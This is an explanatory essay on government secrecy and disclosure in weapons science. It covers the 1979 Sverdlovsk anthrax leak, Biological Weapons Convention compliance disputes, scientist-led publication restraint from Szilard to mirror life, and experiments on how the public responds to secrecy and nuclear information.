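The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had probably spent their days in the first week of April within a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant about 50 kilometres away.

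Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for army reservists inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely did so again that month. From this evidence, Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April and travelled through the air.

The Soviet physicians gave a nearly correct death toll but the wrong cause. The false account could have misled doctors as well as foreigners. The team's case list includes at least 14 people who died before a laboratory confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Military personnel took little or no part in the medical response. An early warning from Compound 19 might have saved some of those who died, but whether anyone there knew of the leak is disputed. Officials there later said they were unaware of any escape,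 whereas Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, described an industrial accident in accounts cited by Medical Xpress (2016).

In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time. The head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt about the admission.

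The investigation is strong evidence that the anthrax came from the compound, because the locations of the patients and animals and the direction of the wind are all consistent with a release there. It did not establish that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Laboratory officials said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that the activities at the compound were not yet known. Proof of the weapons programme came from defectors and from Yeltsin, who had confirmed its existence in April 1992.

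Sverdlovsk also shows that outsiders do not always judge better than governments. American intelligence agencies had been right about the accident since 1980, when independent scientists could not test the Soviet claim that contaminated meat was the cause. But in 1981 the US government accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking villagers in Southeast Asia with toxins, known as yellow rain. Meselson and others examined samples and found mostly pollen in the droppings of wild bees. In both disputes the answer became much clearer once independent scientists could examine physical evidence.

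### How each side came to expect cheating

Many Soviet officials believed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. They had themselves hidden a weapons programme behind civilian institutes, so they could easily imagine that the Americans had done the same. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing. He had personal reasons to present himself as deceived, but other Soviet veterans told similar stories.

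American secrecy encouraged the mistaken Soviet belief that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret weapons programme was continuing. Historians have yet to confirm this from released documents. If it happened, the American officials responsible meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, but they may have helped to justify the Soviet biological weapons programme, which their successors feared more than any other.

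The Americans correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, while Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had a large programme of its own. Neither government could verify its suspicions because the convention gave them no right to inspect. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, so mutual suspicion is at best a partial explanation for the Soviet programme.

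### Defence that looks like attack

Writing in *The New York Times* in September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. It also planned to make a strain of anthrax like one Russian scientists had created, to test the vaccine it was giving American soldiers. The bomb lacked a fuse and other essential parts, and the bomb and the factory used only harmless substitutes for germs.

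Government lawyers approved the bomb as legal because its purpose was defensive, but a State Department official argued that the treaty bans acquiring such a weapon, or even a partial model of one, for any reason. Former officials said that President Clinton was never briefed on the projects and that the White House did not know about the Nevada factory. The CIA's spokesman replied that the agency had briefed White House staff and the congressional committees on its own work.

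The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* cites a European official who said Washington would have been the first to object if another country had done the same. The official worried most that others could now more easily pass off their own work as biodefence.

A calculation with invented proportions supports this worry. Suppose one in five suspicious laboratories is breaking the treaty, and every violator hides its work. If 90 per cent of honest laboratories also hide theirs, learning that a laboratory hides its work raises the chance of a violation only from 20 to 22 per cent. If only 10 per cent of honest laboratories do so, the chance rises to 71 per cent. Openness by law-abiding states therefore makes cheating easier to spot.

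Weeks before the revelations, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have made states declare some of their defensive research sites and open them to inspection. Opponents in both the Clinton and Bush administrations argued that these measures would give enemies a "road map" to American vulnerabilities. The National Security Archive notes that the Bush administration also wanted to protect companies' confidential information. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason for the rejection was to keep the projects secret. The Pentagon's spokeswoman denied any connection.

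The road map argument is a serious reason to keep some test results secret. If a test shows that a vaccine fails against a particular strain, an attacker who reads the published result learns which strain to use, and a new vaccine may take years. The argument is a much weaker reason to hide a project's existence, its purpose, or the legal review that approved it. James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the convention, thought the projects "foolish, but not illegal" and wanted such research done in the open. Some details would still have to stay secret, and a suspicious government could always claim that they concealed a violation.

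Secrecy did not keep dangerous germs away from attackers either. Weeks after the *Times* article, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion.

### Accusations and declarations since 2025

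Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and past programmes. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) counts more than 110 declarations for 2024, a record, from the convention's 186 members. But a declaration can leave out the most important facts. China has submitted one every year since 1989 without mentioning the weapons programme that the United States believes it had until at least the late 1980s.

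The US Department of State concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and raised concerns about China and Iran. It said Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it, and had made disclosing information about the programme a crime. The department found the United States fully compliant and described it as transparent. Some of its findings about other countries may appear only in secret annexes, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

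Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often states cheat, because other programmes might still be undiscovered. The world learned about the Soviet programme through an accident, defectors and the collapse of the state, and about Iraq's through a lost war, UN inspectors and another defector. Secret evidence also produces false alarms. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ factories, largely on the word of one defector, and inspectors never found any.

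Disclosure can also mislead the public. In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents about US funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*). A week later Russia's Defence Ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report (2026) accused Gabbard of echoing Russian disinformation. The US government had acknowledged its support for Ukrainian laboratories for years, and funding a laboratory that studies dangerous diseases does not violate the convention. Gabbard's office made ordinary public health work look suspicious by claiming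 that the funding had been covered up.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that governments were still discussing how to strengthen the convention in December 2026, when the UN secretary-general warned a meeting in Geneva that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers".

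A death in Siberia that autumn renewed the suspicions that followed Sverdlovsk. The victim worked at one of Russia's anti-plague institutes, which prevent outbreaks but once supported the Soviet weapons programme. Young (2026) reports in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* that the authorities initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. They denied that she had plague or that there had been a laboratory accident, but by late October they had not said what killed her (Young, *Russia’s plague lab mystery*). The United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations (quoted in Political Wire, *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death*). None of this is evidence of weapons work, and even an accident at a public health laboratory would not breach the convention. Russia could probably have answered most of the questions by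 publishing the medical findings.

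## Publication restraint led by scientists

Scientists, journals and laboratories practise publication restraint when they delay, shorten or withhold a paper because its results are dangerous, without a government order to do so. Unlike classification, this leaves the decision to people who understand the work, can act within days, and can involve colleagues abroad without checking their security clearances. But the attempts since 1939 suggest that scientists are better at postponing experiments than at hiding results.

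### Szilard's appeal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission. By 1935 he wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

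German chemists split uranium in December 1938. A chain reaction would require each splitting nucleus to release enough neutrons to split others, so the number of neutrons was the result to keep secret. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that such a reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, had answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

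Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi still opposed secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, so the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris with a better plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Prominent British physicists agreed, and so did a rival group in Washington.

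Joliot-Curie refused. He and his two colleagues believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing credit, and then funding, to anyone who broke the agreement. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced the crucial discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 history of the bomb, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

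On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The arithmetic of one refusal

Joliot-Curie's decision is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for the others. If *n* groups each independently publish with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If five groups have the same dangerous result and each has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each group would have to reduce its chance of publishing to about 2 per cent.

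A binding vote helps much more than extra caution. If the five groups agreed to follow the majority, and each still had a 20 per cent chance of favouring publication, at least three would favour it only about 6 per cent of the time. Fermi accepted a majority decision at Columbia, but nobody could make the Paris group accept one.

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, which real laboratories rarely do. A laboratory is more likely to publish if it expects a competitor to, and less likely if it trusts the others to wait. The formula also does not show whether publishing is a mistake. If the result would help doctors stop an epidemic, it is a safeguard that one laboratory can release it against the wishes of the rest.

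### What the wartime silence achieved

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a US government committee on uranium to act. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactors, and he persuaded several others to do the same. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had the most to lose.

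The gaps in this arrangement showed in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which strengthened support for a plan that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun around the start of the month. Breit used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his reviewers controlled all American publication on fission, without any government participation. Authors were promised eventual publication with the original date, which dealt with the French scientists' earlier fear of losing credit.

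The censors' best-known success concerns graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor if it absorbs very few of them. Fermi measured carbon's absorption in the spring of 1940 and found it low enough. Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, and Fermi lost his temper but complied when a senior colleague made the same request. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that it would not work. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, in which Bothe's error made the Germans abandon graphite and depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

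Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that German graphite was too impure. Another German physicist identified the impurities within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army acknowledged them in its review of February 1942, but judged that it was practically impossible to make anything purer. Fermi's encouraging figure resulted partly from experimental errors, and the Americans had suitable graphite only after they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania. If this is right, Fermi's paper might have led German physicists to reconsider graphite, but they still would not have had any they could use.

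Other evidence also suggests that the censorship achieved less than its organisers hoped. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, but the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army something similar in July 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

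### How the state took over

Breit's voluntary system soon became part of a compulsory one. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a new body to direct military research, run mainly by scientists and university presidents. Quist shows in *Security Classification of Information* that these civilians introduced strict need-to-know rules, largely to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data* a March 1942 note in which Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy". The Army took over the project that year and tightened the rules.

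Many leading academics worked within this system during the war, and Quist argues that this made peacetime control seem less strange to them. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, and the final Act restricted both. World Beyond War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State* quotes Wellerstein's judgement that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly" into government control.

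The scientists gave officials a working model for restricting publication, and several later regretted how far secrecy went. They probably did not cause state secrecy, since any government building an atomic bomb in wartime would have imposed it.

### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected.

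About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a graded system in which riskier experiments required stronger barriers and a few kinds were still ruled out. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this system into rules for the researchers it funded.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but it lasted only about seven months and few laboratories could do the work. The rules came under more strain when laboratories were competing. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to be first to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

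The feared accidents did not happen, perhaps because the precautions worked or because the danger was never great. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda when the Soviet government was starting to apply the same techniques to them.

### The cryptographers' bargain

American cryptographers came under pressure from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency feared that open research would help other governments adopt stronger codes and would expose weaknesses in codes the United States planned to use for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two clumsy attempts at control. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional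 society that its symposium might violate arms export law. The Patent Office later ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an invention secret or face up to two years in prison. The symposium went ahead, and the government withdrew the order after protests.

In 1980 nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, formed a study group to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had obtained a clearance for the task, so they could not judge the need for it. They proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA a copy of a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, though they would be free to ignore the outcome. The NSA's director would choose two of the panel's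 members and the president's science adviser the other three.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors. This suggests most research in the field was harmless, but the authors who chose to take part may not have been the ones the agency worried about. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" result would slip through. MIT researchers sent the agency their papers at the same time as they sent them to colleagues for comment, so an objection could easily arrive too late.

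Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, warned that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review. That did not happen, but the agency continued to ask for papers to be withheld. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A reviewer had already passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The arrangement suited the field, which was unusual in having a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency that understood all the papers. Secrecy would also have harmed security, because businesses needed strong codes to protect themselves against fraud and sabotage.

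### Classify it or leave it open

The cryptography dispute was part of a wider argument over whether American universities were leaking technology to the Soviet Union. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that a good deal of technology was leaking, but little of it through open basic science.

President Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the research, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Agencies may not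 restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute provides otherwise.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The exception for statutes is a large loophole, since it leaves both Restricted Data and export controls in place. Officials have used export rules to limit what researchers may present at open meetings, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The directive still stands, and COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Department of Defense had reaffirmed it.

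NSDD-189 protects scientists from vague demands for discretion, but it leaves agencies few options between full secrecy and full publication. This is awkward in biology, where a dangerous result may emerge unexpectedly after a grant is awarded, and the people who need it include doctors and laboratories abroad.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin faced this problem in 2011. With US government funding, each had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

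In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were prepared to do so if officials found a way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them, but officials could not find a workable one. The research was unclassified, and many of the scientists with the strongest claim to see the details worked in countries where the virus was circulating.

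In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing everything after a delay. The American board met again in late March to consider revised papers and new information. It reversed its position on both papers, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both were published by the end of June.

Supporters of the reversal argued that the altered viruses looked less deadly in the revised papers than in early reports, and that the details would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in nature. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had set a one-sided agenda to get the result they wanted. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*, so a decision that began with scientists and journals came to depend partly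 on a government.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They kept it up for a year, whereas the attempt to redact the papers failed after about three months.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, a technology that some of them had spent years working towards. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that such an organism could resist many immune defences, and that someone might be able to build one within 10 to 30 years.

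The group published its reasoning in detail and asked scientists not to build the organism. Drawing attention to the idea was an information hazard, but nobody could yet act on it, and laboratories are unlikely to abandon a line of research without knowing why. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later meetings at Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris won support from hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and others. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) report in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* that congressional staff joined a discussion in Washington that October.

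This kind of agreement becomes harder to maintain as more laboratories become able to do the research. Science Focus quotes the UN's scientific advisory board, which warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let a wider range of people attempt it. If each capable laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five laboratories and 63 per cent with 100. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who gave the warning therefore want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. Others are wary of a ban, partly because mirror-image molecules, which are not alive, might make long-lasting medicines.

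### American policy since July 2026

The United States has moved from voluntary restraint in biology towards refusing to fund certain experiments. In 2014 it stopped funding some work on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it resumed funding with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt and a stricter policy, and the NIH's director announced the policy on 28 July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes the director calling it the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties.

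The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. They include work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity, the revival of extinct pathogens, and mirror life. An independent board takes over reviews from the agencies that fund the research. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for five years. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed instructions.

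The policy applies before research produces a result, so it avoids the choice between classifying a paper and letting everyone read it. But the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the wording is so unclear that the rules could prove too loose or too strict. About 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, around half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infectious disease experts also fear that the country will be less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*. The policy does not cover private funders, and Congress would have to pass a law to include them.

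### Who decided, and who was missing

| Episode | Who decided | What they held back | Who broke ranks | Who was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and a few colleagues | Neutron measurements | The French team | The public; physicists in dictatorships |
| Fission, 1940 | Breit's reviewers | Sensitive American fission papers | Nobody known | The public and most of Congress |
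| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Some experiments | Nobody known | The public; any discussion of weapons |
| Cryptography, from 1980 | Academics and the NSA | Passages or papers the NSA objected to | The source of the 1989 leak | Ordinary users of codes |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | An American board and two journals | Methods, for some months | Nobody; the board changed its mind | Most countries where the virus circulated |
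| Mirror life, from 2024 | 38 scientists, then wider meetings | Creation of mirror bacteria | Nobody known | Most of the public |

Scientists worked across national borders more easily than officials did, but Szilard's plan included only friendly democracies. Bohr described it as cooperation among laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries". The biologists included more countries, and Soviet scientists attended Asilomar.

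The people who best understand an experiment often want to do it. Flu researchers dominated the meeting that favoured full publication of the bird flu papers. But scientists sometimes act against their own interests. Berg postponed his own work, and some of the mirror life group came to oppose a goal they had been pursuing. Such restraint may be easier when the experiment is still years away and no competitor is close to finishing.

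None of these groups had a mandate from the people who would suffer if the group was wrong. Restraint over experiments at least lets the public join the decision later. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work and appointed a board of local citizens, none of them researchers in the field. The board questioned experts for months, then recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards. The council could do this because the biologists had described the danger openly, whereas Szilard in 1939 was trying to keep people from learning that there was anything to discuss.

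## How the public responds to secrecy and to disclosure

The citizens' board in Cambridge questioned experts for months before it decided. Very few people will ever question experts about nuclear weapons for that long. The harm secrecy does to public debate therefore depends partly on how ordinary people react when a government withholds information, and on what they do with the facts once they are public. Researchers have tested both, mostly with polls and short experiments.

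### Secrecy as a sign of quality

In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), University of Colorado psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd concluded from three experiments that people treat secrecy as a sign that information is of high quality. A press article reposted on a forum as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) describes the first two. In one, 97 Americans played State Department advisers recommending whether to support four foreign politicians. They learned one good and one bad thing about each. The researchers told some of them that the bad information had been classified and the good information was public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was.

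In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and they argued different sides. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one paper. Students rated the quality of the National Security Council paper 8 out of 11 when it had the stamp and 6.89 when it did not.

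*Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes psychologists' account of one of their experiments, which used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and thought the government decisions based on it were wiser.

The first two experiments had small samples and found modest effects. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) gives overall averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on an 11-point scale. If those averages come from the second experiment, and its two groups were about equal in size, the stamp raised the rating of the National Security Council paper by about a point and barely changed that of the State Department paper.

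It is also debatable whether these people were mistaken. Several of Schneier's readers objected that governments write public papers partly to persuade, while officials writing for one another can be franker and can draw on secret sources. The objection is fair, and the psychologists agree that secret information is sometimes better. But much of what officials classify doesn't need protection, so a classified stamp is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

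The third result is the most worrying for public debate. If people think a decision is wiser because it rests on secret information, secrecy protects the decision from criticism whether or not the information is good. The psychologists suggested that this helped explain why most Americans accepted the National Security Agency's tracking of phone records in 2013. That is speculation, since their experiments covered only obscure arms sales and foreign elections. Their participants also read the supposedly secret material, which citizens judging a real nuclear policy usually can't do.

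### When people can see that something is missing

Nyhan (2016), in *New Monkey Cage*, summarises two experiments in which he and his students showed people official documents that addressed a well-known conspiracy theory. The complete documents reduced belief in the theory, but versions with passages apparently blacked out reduced it less or not at all. Nyhan thinks this helps explain why withholding 28 pages of a congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 encouraged talk of a cover-up.

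The two sets of results are compatible if people think well of secrets they have been shown and badly of secrets still hidden from them. If so, the heavily censored nuclear records that agencies release may do little to reassure anyone.

Most people tolerate some official secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports an experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret talks, but accepted them more when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely. They accepted them less when the government used secrecy to avoid criticism at home. Maxey and Butler (2025), in *Documents and democracy*, also found that Americans tolerate secrecy, but that learning that a White House had mishandled classified documents lowered their confidence in democracy as a whole.

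These attitudes are close to Dennis Thompson's test for legitimate secrecy, though citizens still depend on officials to give their real reasons. Officials can also release secrets selectively. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports experiments in which disclosures by unnamed officials could raise support for military action, because people inferred that the action was succeeding.

### Public facts that few people know

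If secrecy were the main reason for public ignorance about nuclear weapons, people should know much more about what governments have published. Benoît Pelopidas tested this in June 2018 by polling 7,000 people aged 18 to 50 in nine European countries. *Nagasaki's shadows* (The Conversation, 2019) gives the results.

| What respondents had to know | Share who were right |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions cause mass fires | 57.5% |
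| Roughly how many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 25% |
| Roughly how many nuclear weapons exist | Under 22% |
| Which nine countries have them, with no wrong answers | 3.6% |
| How many their own country has (Britain) | 2.9% |
| How many their own country has (France) | 1.7% |
| How many nuclear tests there have been since 1945 | Under 2% |

Even the first figure may overstate what the public knows, since a third of respondents also thought that nuclear explosions cause erosion. Secrecy could explain why Belgians or Italians don't know how many American bombs are in their country, because governments do not officially confirm the number. But it cannot explain the British and French results, because both governments had published their totals.

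The errors tend to follow what journalists and experts talk about. Nearly 45 per cent of respondents wrongly listed Iran as a nuclear power, after years of news coverage of its programme. Pelopidas therefore warns against blaming citizens for their ignorance, and says experts are often overconfident too. He also found no simple pattern of younger people forgetting the Cold War. People in their forties were better at naming the United States and Russia as nuclear powers, but no better at estimating how many nuclear tests there had been.

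Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner surveyed 1,133 American adults in February 2023 for *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*. Only 30 per cent called themselves at least somewhat familiar with American nuclear weapons policy, and 20 per cent said the same of its cost. A third said they got no information about nuclear policy from any source. Six in ten wanted to learn more, and some of them asked about things the government keeps secret, such as whom the United States targets and under what circumstances.

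In one survey, 56 per cent of people who said they were familiar with nuclear policy thought nuclear weapons made the country safer, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. This casts doubt on the assumption that informed citizens would turn against the weapons, but the survey did not test actual knowledge, and people who already favour the arsenal may read more about it.

### One minute on nuclear winter

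Scientists have discussed nuclear winter openly since the early 1980s, but most people know little about it. That makes it a good subject for testing how people respond when they learn something important that they had missed. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online polling company. Half first answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for one minute at two graphics based on the famine estimates of Xia and colleagues. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, and rated several possible responses.

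| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Did not see the graphics | Saw the graphics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) |

Ingram's report is inconsistent about which counts belong to which of the two countries, and the table uses the version that fits his national totals better. He calls all his results statistically significant. By the usual two-sided test, the combined drop of 3.3 percentage points is significant, but neither country's drop is significant alone. The true effect could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 6 points.

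Ingram emphasises that support for a strike fell further among people who backed the parties then in power, from 33 to 22 per cent for British Conservatives and from 25 to 16 per cent for American Democrats. But the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30, while the number of other Americans who did rose from 62 to 65, so the overall American drop of 27 came entirely from Democrats. Either the graphics persuaded only Democrats, or chance exaggerated the difference between the groups.

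The cause of the drop is also unclear, because only the first group had to estimate how many people would die of blast, radiation and starvation in a major nuclear war before seeing the news reports. Some of the drop may have come from thinking about mass death for a few minutes rather than from learning anything new.

Other experiments point in the same direction. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support for Their Use*, the campaign group World BEYOND War's summary of two experiments, reports that vivid descriptions of the consequences made people less willing to support a nuclear attack. However, support was higher when the president made the decision than when people had to make it themselves.

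In a real crisis, people would also hear arguments for using nuclear weapons. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) studies how Americans respond to conflicting information. It argues that a message against nuclear use works best if it is new to people, seems important to them and remains persuasive after they hear the other side's reply. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that, in the same research, warnings about setting a precedent for other countries reduced support for nuclear use the most. A secret casualty estimate would be new to the public if disclosed, but it would still have to seem important and remain persuasive after the other side replied.

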